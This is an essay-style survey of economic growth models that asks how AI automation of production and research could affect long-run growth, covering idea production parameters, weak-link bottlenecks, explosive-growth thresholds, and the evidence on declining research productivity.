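The eventual gain depends only on the ratio λ/(1−φ), but the speed depends on λ separately. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, the ratio is again one third, so doubling research still eventually raises technology by 26%. But growth jumps only to 1.41%, and after 50 years technology is 14% above its old path instead of 21%. Trammell and Korinek note that the main empirical study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, can estimate the ratio but not the two parameters separately. So even a good estimate of how much AI-driven research will eventually add would not show how soon people will benefit.

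### Automating some research tasks once

AI will probably do some research tasks and leave others to people, rather than multiply all research input by the same factor. Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research, with tasks such as running experiments, analysing data and writing up results. If the elasticity of substitution between these tasks (σ) is below 1, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

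One wave of automation then works much like a one-time increase in the number of researchers. Let the automated share of research tasks rise from 50% to 60%, with σ = 0.5. Effective research labour then rises by 56%. In goods production, the same step could eventually raise output by 56%, but in research, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, it eventually raises technology by 1.56^(1/3), or only 16%. In this example, automating research therefore has a smaller effect than automating the same share of tasks in production. (It is also a much smaller job, since research is only a few percent of the economy.)

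Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how large a single boost could be for a laboratory with a fixed budget and fixed prices for labour and machines. The table below assumes that a third of the budget initially goes to machines, half of the tasks are automated, and σ is 0.5. The first column of results comes from Jones's formulas. The last column is the cube root of those results, which is the eventual effect on technology if φ is −2.

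| What AI does infinitely well | Initial growth, times the old rate | Eventual technology, times the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| All of the tasks machines do now | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| Those, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 | 1.59 |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 | 6.1 |

To get the tenfold boost from the earlier example, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now, even if it did every automated task infinitely well. Making AI better at tasks it can already do helps much less.

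The estimate that σ is about 0.5 in research comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which compared teams of researchers in hundreds of fields. The teams differed in their people rather than their machines, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI. But the history of computing supports the estimate. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design, which involve little except cognitive work, far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments take much of the time.

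If σ equals 1, even one step of automation raises growth permanently, as in Zeira's model. Long-run growth is λn/(1−φ−λa), where a is the automated share of tasks. With λ = 1, φ = −2 and a workforce that grows 3% a year, raising a from 50% to 60% lifts growth from 1.20% to 1.25%. That extra 0.05 percentage points a year would take about 300 years to add up to the one-time 16% gain that the same step produces when σ is 0.5.

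Other values of φ can make the σ = 1 case explosive. Charles Jones shows that if φ is one third and λ is 1, growth explodes once machines do two thirds of research tasks. Yet microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have automated research for over a century, and US growth has not sped up. This makes the model harder to believe with φ that high, but doesn't refute it, because growth might have slowed without these tools, as Jones says.

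### Automating more research every year

If laboratories automate a constant fraction of their remaining tasks every year, the effective number of researchers keeps growing, as effective labour does in goods production. With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that this adds a permanent term to growth:

g = λ(n + c)/(1−φ)

Here c is the yearly growth in effective researchers due to automation. It equals the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by 1−σ. If laboratories automate 0.5% of the remaining tasks a year and σ is 0.5, c is 1%. Technology growth then rises from 1% to 1.33% for as long as automation continues. The same pace of automation in goods production would add one percentage point to growth, three times as much.

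Automating research raises the growth rate if the automation continues and, as in goods production, proceeds faster than it did before AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a version of its model in which AI produces knowledge without human supervision. Growth in that version also lasts only if AI's effectiveness or research input keeps rising.

But the formula has a limit, because laboratories need machines for the newly automated tasks, and those machines come out of the economy's output. If effective research labour grows faster than the stock of machines, machines become the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then cannot exceed λn/(1−φ−λ), where n is the growth rate of the whole workforce. In this example, if the workforce and the number of researchers both grow 3% a year, the ceiling is 1.5%. Automating 0.75% of the remaining tasks each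 year is enough to reach it, and automating faster does not raise long-run growth further.

With a constant workforce and φ = −2, the ceiling is zero. Aghion and colleagues say that automation can sustain growth with a constant number of researchers, but only if capital grows fast enough, a condition they state in a footnote. When λ is 1 and the workforce is constant, this condition requires φ to be positive.

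The ceiling rises if research machines keep improving for reasons outside the model. If they improve 5% a year, the ceiling becomes (5% + 3%)/2, or 4%. AI chips and software have been improving much faster than 5%, so the ceiling may not matter for a long time. But better chips also come from research, and assuming that they improve doesn't explain why the improvement should continue forever.

### Automating all of research

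Suppose AI can do every research task, but making goods still requires people. Capital then replaces researchers in the idea production function. Capital grows along with output, and output equals A·L, so research input now grows at g + n instead of n. The condition for constant growth becomes (1−φ)g = λ(g + n), which gives

g = λn/(1−φ−λ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, long-run growth rises from n/3 to n/2. This equals the ceiling above, because partial automation cannot sustain faster growth than full automation.

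Full automation creates a feedback loop in which better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research machines. This loop is too weak to sustain itself. Each 1% improvement in technology provides 1% more research input, but the economy then needs 3% more of it to keep growing at the same rate. The remaining 2% has to come from a growing workforce.

The gain is therefore modest, and it may be smaller than n/2 implies. Research input has grown 3% a year partly because a rising share of people went into research, which cannot continue indefinitely. If the workforce grows 1% a year, full automation raises long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5%. That is still below the 1% that the current growth of research input supports. If the workforce stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

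However, the result is sensitive to the ratio λ/(1−φ). If the ratio is one third, full automation raises growth by half. If it is 0.6, which Trammell and Korinek cite as an estimate that corrects for the falling average ability of researchers, full automation raises growth from 0.6n to 1.5n. The result also depends on how one measures technology. If φ = −2 describes TFP and goods production uses ordinary capital, full automation doubles the growth of output per worker, from n/2 to n.

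The transition could be much more dramatic than the long-run result. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Using them all for research would double research input, as in the first example, and eventually raise technology by 26%. But this computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Five more years at that pace would provide 640 million virtual researchers, which would eventually make the level of technology about four times as high.

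*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further, assuming λ = 0.75, φ = −1.4 and AI research effort that grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort. Technology becomes about 50 times more advanced over that decade, a gain that would otherwise take over 300 years. This is still a level effect if research effort then returns to its old growth rate of 4% a year. By the model's formula, technology growth would fall from around 50% a year to 4.5% within another ten years, and eventually to 1.25%.

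### When automated research becomes explosive

Aghion and colleagues also give an example in which automating research makes income infinite in a finite time, which they call a singularity. They assume that new technology per year equals K·A^φ, where K is capital, and show that a singularity follows if φ is positive. K has no exponent in this formula, so they implicitly set λ to 1.

The general condition follows from the feedback loop. Capital is roughly proportional to A·L, so putting it in place of researchers makes the growth rate proportional to

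A^(λ+φ−1) · L^λ

Each advance in technology slows later growth if λ + φ is below 1 and speeds it up if λ + φ is above 1. In the second case, growth becomes explosive even with a constant workforce. At exactly 1, a constant workforce can sustain constant growth. Trammell and Korinek get the same condition for explosive growth, φ > 1−λ, when research is fully automated. With λ = 1, this becomes φ > 0, so the two papers agree.

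A singularity in finite time need not be soon. In a simplified version that Aghion and colleagues solve exactly, with A in place of K, the time until income becomes infinite is 1 divided by φ times the initial growth rate. If φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2%, that is 100 years. Growth reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90. (Real economies would hit some physical limit before income became infinite, but growth could become extremely fast first.)

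With λ = 1 and φ = −2, λ + φ is −1, far below the threshold. Those values describe human research, and Trammell and Korinek give some reasons why they might not apply to AI. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas more computing power can go into larger and better connected systems. Returns to additional research might then diminish more slowly, which would mean a higher λ. An AI might also find useful combinations among far more ideas than a person can keep in mind, which could raise φ.

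Aghion and colleagues are more cautious about φ. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and AI could overcome that problem. But if ideas are getting harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, AI would face the same shortage. Both arguments are plausible, and there is little direct evidence about λ or φ for research that machines do by themselves.

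A single φ for the whole economy may also be misleading. For computer chips, Charles Jones reports that φ is about 0.8 if λ is 1, which is well above the threshold. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, present a model with separate idea production functions for AI and for other technology, in which progress in each makes researchers in the other more productive. Let a be λ/(1−φ) for ordinary research and b the same ratio for AI research. If the number of researchers in both grows at n, ordinary technology grows at

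a(1 + b)n / (1 − ab)

If a is one third and n is 3%, growth is 3% a year when b is 1 and 9% when b is 2. When b reaches 3, no constant growth rate is possible and growth becomes explosive. The chip figures imply that b is about 5.

Almeida and colleagues nonetheless conclude from their simulations that explosive growth would require specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. The link from ordinary technology back to AI research is a strong assumption. If general progress doesn't make AI researchers more productive, the loop disappears, and even with b at 5, growth settles at 6%. That would still be a very large increase in the growth rate, but it would last only as long as the number of AI researchers kept growing.

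*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback between research sectors and finds a much larger effect. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result comes partly from an economic loop in the model, in which higher output pays for more research. Still, it shows that the modest rise from n/3 to n/2 depends on assuming that all research has the same diminishing returns.

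## What happens when AI automates production and research together?

If AI automates both production and research, higher output pays for more machines and more research, research improves technology, and better technology raises output again. This feedback loop can make growth explosive even when new ideas quickly become harder to find. It can also weaken and leave only a higher level of output, usually because people remain essential to some part of production or research. Trammell and Korinek note that economists have studied automating both activities together even less than automating either alone.

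### How strong the loop has to be

The loop is easiest to follow when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, equals 1, as in Zeira's model. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, let b be their share of research tasks, and keep the number of people constant. Now suppose the capital stock grows by 1%:

1. Firms have 1% more machines, which raises output by a%.
2. Laboratories also have 1% more machines. Research input rises by b%, and technology eventually rises by λb/(1−φ)%.
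3. Better technology raises output by the same percentage, so the total gain in output is a + λb/(1−φ)%.
4. People save a constant fraction of output, so capital eventually grows by that total too, and the next round begins.

If the total in step 3 is below 1%, each round is smaller than the last. Output keeps rising, but with a constant population its growth rate falls toward zero. If the total is above 1%, each round is larger than the last, and income becomes infinite in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek write the same condition as

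γ = λb / ((1−a)(1−φ)) > 1

When γ is exactly 1, a constant number of people can sustain constant growth.

This result comes from Aghion and colleagues, who used it to show that a singularity doesn't require complete automation. In their example, machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and φ is also one half. With λ at 1, γ is 2, well above the threshold. Philip Trammell found a mistake in their published proof, but the threshold was right. Charles Jones has since marked the faulty step in an annotated copy and linked to two other proofs, one by Trammell and one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

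With φ at −2, the loop is much weaker. If λ is 1, research can add at most a third of a percentage point to each round. An economy where machines do a third of production tasks and half of research tasks gets back only 0.5% from each 1% of extra capital. Growth would explode only if machines did more than 75% of the tasks in each activity, or all of the research and more than two thirds of production tasks.

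However, US firms had already automated 81% of production tasks by 2023, according to the ChatGPT-based measure that Jones and Tonetti use. If σ were 1 and all tasks mattered equally, capital would have earned about 81% of income that year instead of the 42% it did earn, and the economy would have passed the threshold once machines did 57% of research. This is another reason to doubt that tasks substitute for one another that easily.

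### Why weak links remove the threshold

Adding 1% more capital directly raises output by 1% times capital's share of income. That share is constant when σ is 1, but it falls as machines accumulate if σ is below 1 and the automated share of tasks is fixed.

Suppose machines do 95% of production tasks, σ is 0.5, and capital initially earns 90% of income. A 1% increase in capital then raises output by 0.9% before any contribution from research, so a little automated research is enough to push the loop past the threshold. Once capital per worker has risen tenfold, capital's share falls to 47%. With φ at −2, even fully automated research would bring the total gain in output to only 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so the loop can no longer sustain itself. After a hundredfold rise, capital's share is 8%. The boom looked explosive for a while, but it was transitional growth toward a much higher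 level of output.

Aghion and colleagues call σ below 1 the natural case for research partly because, with σ above 1, ordinary capital accumulation would produce explosive growth even without new automation. Trammell and Korinek see this as part of a wider habit, arguing that most economists ignore explosive growth because the profession prefers models with roughly constant growth, not because every plausible model rules it out. That criticism is fair, but the evidence from computers and from capital-labour substitution also points to σ below 1.

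### Partial and complete automation

With weak links, the long-run result depends on whether people still do any essential tasks, and whether those tasks are in production or research. The table applies when σ is below 1 for both activities, φ is below 1, and the workforce grows at rate n.

| | People still do some research tasks | Machines do all research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **People still do some production tasks** | A higher level of output. Growth returns to λn/(1−φ) when automation stops | Growth rises once, to λn/(1−φ−λ), if λ + φ is below 1. Above 1, income becomes infinite in finite time |
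| **Machines do all production tasks** | The growth rate rises without limit, but income stays finite at every date | Income becomes infinite in finite time, even if φ is far below zero |

Fully automating production has a larger effect than fully automating research, at least when ideas quickly become harder to find. It produces an A·K economy, in which any lasting improvement in technology raises the growth rate.

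The difference between the two cells in the bottom row can take a long time to matter. The fully automated economy from the A·K example saves 21% of output and starts with technology improving 1% a year, so output initially grows 3% a year. Here λ is 1 and φ is −2. If a constant number of human researchers remains essential, growth reaches 4.9% after 50 years and 6.4% after a century. If machines also do all the research, using a constant share of capital, growth reaches about 8.6% after 50 years, and income becomes infinite after about 97 years.

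Complete automation has to include building the machines, and natural resources must not become the new weak link. How much resources matter again depends on how easily machines can substitute for them. Suppose landowners receive 10% of income and σ between land and machines is 1. With φ at −2, a 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.9% directly and by 0.33% through research. The total is more than 1%, which is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, land's share of income rises as capital accumulates, and the direct return to capital shrinks.

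The laws of physics could have the same effect. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face a thermodynamic limit. An AI that did every task might still be limited by the supply of electricity.

### Letting firms decide what to automate

The discussion so far assumes that the automated share of tasks is fixed. But firms keep automating, and an economy might approach complete automation without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process in the second half of their paper.

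In their model, a constant share of output pays for research, so anything that automates production also automates research. New ideas follow the usual idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, and σ is 0.3. Ideas help machines much more than people. In the main calibration, a 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% better at every task and machines 4.13% better. Machines have a larger advantage at some tasks than at others, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. The workforce grows 1% a year, investment takes 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

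Jones and Tonetti choose the pattern of machines' advantages across tasks to fit the automated share of tasks and capital's share of income since 1950. They assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, which they say they chose "via introspection". How good machines will eventually be at the hardest tasks can't be determined from past data, so they try three different assumptions about it.

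In one case, machines never learn 3% of the tasks. Those tasks eventually account for all income, and growth falls to about 0.5%, the rate at which people improve. (The model's equations imply that growth would eventually fall further, to about 0.2%, because slower output growth also slows research growth.) In another case, machines learn every task by some date, capital's share of income rises to 100%, and growth explodes.

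The baseline is in between. The share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%. Whether growth then explodes depends on a feedback measure that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) · (θ_people + s/(1−s) · θ_machines)

Here s is capital's share of income, and the two θ terms are the 0.5 and 4.13 given above. Φ measures how much further a 1% rise in output eventually raises output through research. With 1% more output, research input rises 1% and ideas rise a third of a percent. Each 1% increase in ideas raises output by 0.5% through better workers and by 0.57 × 4.13, or about 2.36%, through better machines, including the extra capital and automation that follow. The rise of a third of a percent in ideas therefore adds 0.95% to output.

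Because Φ is below 1, the loop cannot sustain itself, and population growth has to supply the rest. Research input grows as fast as total output, which is growth per person plus n. Growth per person is therefore Φ times (g + n), and solving for g gives

g = Φn/(1−Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, that is 19% a year. So the calibration based on past patterns eventually produces a very large growth-rate effect, but growth rises extremely slowly, from 2% in 2020 to only 2.5% in 2075.

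Jones and Tonetti also run a calibration in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The results for both are:

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement minus people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
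| Later growth per person, baseline | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with old trend, baseline | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Ending if people always do 3% of tasks | Growth falls to about 0.5% | Growth falls to about 0.5% |
| Ending if their share shrinks toward zero | Growth rises toward 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Ending if machines do everything | Explosive growth, after at least 75 years | Infinite income around 2060 |

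If past patterns continue, the three outcomes will be indistinguishable for about 75 years. Someone who saw growth rise slowly from 2% to 2.5% couldn't tell whether it would eventually fall to 0.5%, reach 19% or explode. Even the 13% gain by 2060 adds an average of only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

In the computer calibration, the outcomes diverge within a few decades. Even with Φ above 2, income takes about 40 years from the start to become infinite, because firms first have to automate the remaining weak links. (A rough formula that reduces the model to a single equation gives 23 years.) The simulation's calendar dates are better read as years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, if it ever does. The simulation has income per person growing 4.2% a year in 2020 and more than 6% by 2030, and US growth has not followed that path.

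### How much depends on Φ

On past patterns, Φ is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs decide whether growth explodes. If capital's share settled at 38% instead of 36%, with everything else unchanged, Φ would pass 1. If it stayed at its 2023 value of 42%, Φ would be 1.16. (The March version appears to print two of its parameters in swapped order. As printed, they would give a capital share of 41% and explosive growth.)

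Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses quantities closer to the data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

With 0.5%, 1.7%, σ = 0.3 and 3%, Φ is about 1. If the automation rate is half as high, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%, below today's rate. If σ is 0.5, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes. The evidence on the automation rate and σ is too weak to rule out either change.

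In Jones and Tonetti's January slides, whether growth eventually explodes makes little difference to income over the next few decades. Their baseline used σ = 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40 and explosive growth, yet income in 2060 was only 19% above trend. Lowering σ to 0.3 made the growth rate finite and reduced the 2060 figure to 13%. The near-term path is therefore much less sensitive to σ than the long-run one, as long as automation continues at roughly its historical pace.

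Jones presented newer runs in May. The results are similar when automation follows past patterns, with income about 15% above trend instead of 13%. Growth is faster in the computer case, at 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, reports that σ is now 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so other settings must have changed as well.

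### Models with a faster loop

Davidson and colleagues model a much faster loop, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a sequence that begins with AI models developing better AI models. If the resulting intelligence spreads through the economy, it speeds up other technologies and the production of goods and services. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), starts from the stronger argument that millions of automated AI researchers could themselves solve whatever still prevents full automation.

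The first difference from Jones and Tonetti is where the loop starts. In their model, a single stock of ideas with φ = −2 improves everything and initially grows 1% a year. Davidson and colleagues model separate research sectors that benefit from one another's progress, and they base their simulation on recent trends in AI, a field that moves much faster than the economy. They also start with software research fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti let automation emerge gradually as machines become cheaper than people.

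The two papers' conclusions about weak links are closer than their headline numbers suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also explodes if automation is fast enough and no essential task stays with people forever. The disagreement is mainly about speed, and neither paper's calibration settles it.

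When AI automates software research, the speed of economic growth depends partly on how much intelligence can improve physical work. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks. If physical tasks are essential to production, which they think is uncontroversial, output explodes only if the AI can also speed up progress at those tasks without limit. Whether a superintelligent AI could improve physical tasks quickly is a much harder question, and economists cannot answer it with a growth model.

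Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model has a similar loop, in which investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks and the added output pays for more computing. The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* groups it with the work of Davidson and his coauthors because both use semi-endogenous growth theory. Under that theory, rich countries already grow about as fast as their supply of workers and researchers allows. AI could relieve both shortages at once, so growth can rise dramatically. Under the same theory, a one-time boost to research has only a level effect, but the loop can raise growth because it keeps adding researchers as output grows.

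According to the essay, automating a large enough part of both production and research also makes growth become infinite in finite time, provided σ is above 1. With weak links, the automated share must keep rising toward 100%.

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model leads to steadier growth. In it, computers can eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic scenario they cannot. Output therefore comes to grow at the same rate as computing power, rather than being driven by research that keeps accelerating. If computing power grows steadily, AI has a lasting effect on the growth rate. Growth becomes explosive only if computing power itself accelerates.

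Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is about when general-purpose robots will work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor predicts about 2030, while the slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor also objects that the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose learning systems can do. This is a good objection to extrapolating the 1.7%. The main evidence for the faster date is weaker, since it is largely AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, such as the growing length of the tasks it can complete in tests by the research group METR. The prediction assumes physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, because their spread has taken more than 20 years since a famous desert race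 in 2005.

σ still seems to matter once the weak links are no longer human labour, though the post argues otherwise. If energy becomes the limit, as Bayesian Investor itself expects, σ determines how severe the limit is.

By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3 and a stable capital share, 30% growth would require firms to automate about 21% of the remaining tasks every year, 12 times the historical estimate. That would halve the tasks left for people roughly every three years. Firms would also need enough machines to do those tasks. If investment stays at 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy growing 30% a year has capital worth less than 0.6 times its yearly output, compared with 2.5 times at the start of the simulations. Either each dollar of capital would have to produce more than four times as much as it does now, or people would have to invest a far larger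 share of their income.

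## Do new ideas really get harder to find?

Most of the calculations so far set φ, which measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new ideas, at −2. At that value, the effect of a one-time boost to research on growth eventually fades, whereas if φ were 1, the boost would raise growth for good.

Economists test this by measuring *research productivity*, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(φ−1). When φ is 1, research productivity stays constant, so doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate. When φ is −2, research productivity falls by about 3% for each 1% improvement in technology.

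### The whole economy

In 1995, Charles Jones argued that research productivity was not constant, because the amount of research had grown enormously while the economy's growth rate had not risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues published the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020); the figures here are from their 2017 working paper. For the whole US economy, they measure research output by TFP growth in each decade. They measure research input by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property, such as software and films, by the average earnings of college-educated men.

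Dividing research spending by wages gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This isn't a headcount, as the OECD explains in a review of this evidence, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. The adjustment matters because a research team of constant size costs more each year as the country gets richer. Without it, research productivity would appear to fall even if φ were 1.

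Research input measured in this way rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would have risen by the same factor, but it fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that pace, the United States has to double its research input about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

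Dividing the 5.1% yearly fall in research productivity by TFP growth of about 1.5% a year gives 3.4. This equals 1−φ, so φ is −2.4, somewhat below the −2 that Charles Jones uses. The difference matters little here, because doubling research eventually raises technology by 23% if φ is −2.4 and by 26% if it is −2.

These estimates assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on the right value. They also argue that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. AI could expand research suddenly. If λ is 0.5, the same data imply a φ of about −1, and doubling research eventually raises technology by 19%. So φ is much less certain than the eventual gain.

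A strongly negative φ could also make growth unstable. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a model in which old knowledge becomes obsolete, in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*. If technology gets ahead of its long-run path, new ideas can become so hard to find that they no longer replace the knowledge that becomes obsolete. Technology then falls below the path, ideas become easier to find, and the cycle can repeat. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test rather than an estimate.

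### Chips, crops and medicine

Research productivity could be constant within each product even if the economy-wide average is not, so Bloom and colleagues also measure it in narrower fields. The last column below is 1 minus their estimate of how quickly returns diminish.

| Field and period | Rise in research input | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | −2.4 |
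| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | −3.5 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2-fold | −3.3% | −2.7 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | −0.1 |

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Yet φ is higher for chips than for the whole economy, because research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% that chips improved. It fell quickly overall because chips improved so much. Demand for computing was strong enough to pay for the extra research.

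In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year shows little trend, while research spending rose 9-fold after 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but partly recovered by 2014. For cancer, productivity measured as years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. But it had risen in the decade before 1985, and when research is measured by all publications on cancer instead of clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

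Research productivity falls in nearly all of these cases, but by such different amounts that there may be no single φ to extrapolate to AI-driven research. A boost that goes mostly to fields like chips would last much longer than one that goes to corn.

### Could the measurements be wrong?

TFP is a poor measure of new ideas because it also rises when, for example, workers move to better-run firms. But most of the measured decline in research productivity comes from growth in the amount of research, so errors in TFP cannot easily explain the decline. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true TFP growth in the 2000s would have had to be about 41 times the measured rate.

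A more serious problem is that statistics may miss much of the research done in earlier decades, which would exaggerate the growth in research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and try to include firms that have since disappeared or faded. In the chip industry, for example, Intel did only 0.4% of the research in 1971, so counting Intel alone would make research productivity appear to fall by a factor of 347 instead of 18. Their most conservative measure still gives a factor of 8.

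Research productivity could also fall for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of ideas. Established firms may spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position. Philip Trammell's essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* also mentions Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and changes in research culture have made scientists less productive. If so, the measured φ reflects both the difficulty of discovery and problems that institutions could fix. Trammell guesses that increasing difficulty explains most but not all of the decline.

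Another objection is that growth may require more research even if researchers find as many ideas as ever, as the title of the working paper *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* suggests. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they write that a more accurate title for their own paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is also more relevant to AI's effect on growth.

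### Spreading research over more products

The main rivals to semi-endogenous growth models are the *second-wave* models of the late 1990s, in which research spreads over more products as the population grows. Total research can then rise 23-fold without raising the growth rate, even though φ is 1 within each product line.

The case studies of chips and crops seem to refute this, because research on those products rose many times over while progress did not speed up. The data on listed firms also seem to count against it, since research per firm grew by 2.4% to 8.8% a year, depending on the sample. But those samples follow firms that survived and grew for decades. Laincz and Peretto found that the number of US firms rises with population and that the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable.

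*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth can stay constant even if ideas get harder to find within each product. In the model, existing firms improve their products until they run out of ideas. New firms then introduce different products with more room for improvement. For example, digital cameras arrived when film cameras could improve little further. At any time, some products are stuck and others are improving quickly, so average quality rises at a constant rate.

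This works only because each new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average. If new products started at a fixed quality, progress would be lost whenever an old product disappeared, and the model would become semi-endogenous again. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cite evidence that newer manufacturing plants start out more productive than earlier ones. That supports the assumption, but it doesn't show that starting quality stays exactly proportional to the average forever with a constant amount of research.

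The model allows for falling research productivity, but it fits chips and corn less well. In its calibration, a product can be improved for about four years on average before ideas run out. Chips improved for more than four decades, and the industry kept up the pace by doing ever more research rather than by moving to a different product. A defender could reply that each generation of chips is a new product, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

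The two theories differ most in how population growth affects economic growth. In this calibration, output per person grows 2% a year, and that rate falls only to 1.78% if population growth drops from 1% to zero. In a semi-endogenous model without automation, the same drop would eventually reduce growth in output per person to zero.

### The problem of too many products

Trammell's 2025 paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* finds that nearly all second-wave models have a strange implication. In these models, growth depends on research per product, so a country could grow faster by having fewer products.

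Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on each product, and each product improves 2% a year. If the country gives up half of its products and moves their researchers to the rest, each remaining product has 2,000 researchers and improves 4% a year. Halving variety reduces the value of consumption by only about 21% if the elasticity of substitution between products is 4, the figure Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues use. The faster growth makes up for that loss in 12 years, and consumption is higher from then on than it would otherwise have been.

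In the standard models, the country can do this again. Taken literally, the models imply that it could reach infinite output arbitrarily fast by quickly shrinking its range of products toward zero. That extreme case requires researchers to switch products instantly. But *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, just returning to the variety of early modern times would be worth as much as raising the level of output roughly 100-fold.

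If that were possible, some country, firm or charity should have tried it. There are two ways to avoid or accept the conclusion that they all missed an enormous opportunity, and Trammell works out in an essay what each means for AI.

One is to assume that extra research on a single product quickly becomes almost useless. In a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, progress depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. There might even be a maximum rate at which any product can improve, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Automating research alone would then add little to growth. If machines also did all the production, the growth rate would still rise without limit, because robots would build more robots and keep getting better at it. But income would stay finite at every date, whereas the same automation with semi-endogenous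 research would make it infinite by some finite date.

The other is to accept that the world has wasted most of its research. Firms keep developing variations on existing products because each inventor needs a monopoly to earn back the cost. In that case, automated researchers could raise growth enormously by coordinating on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

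I find neither escape comfortable for the theory.

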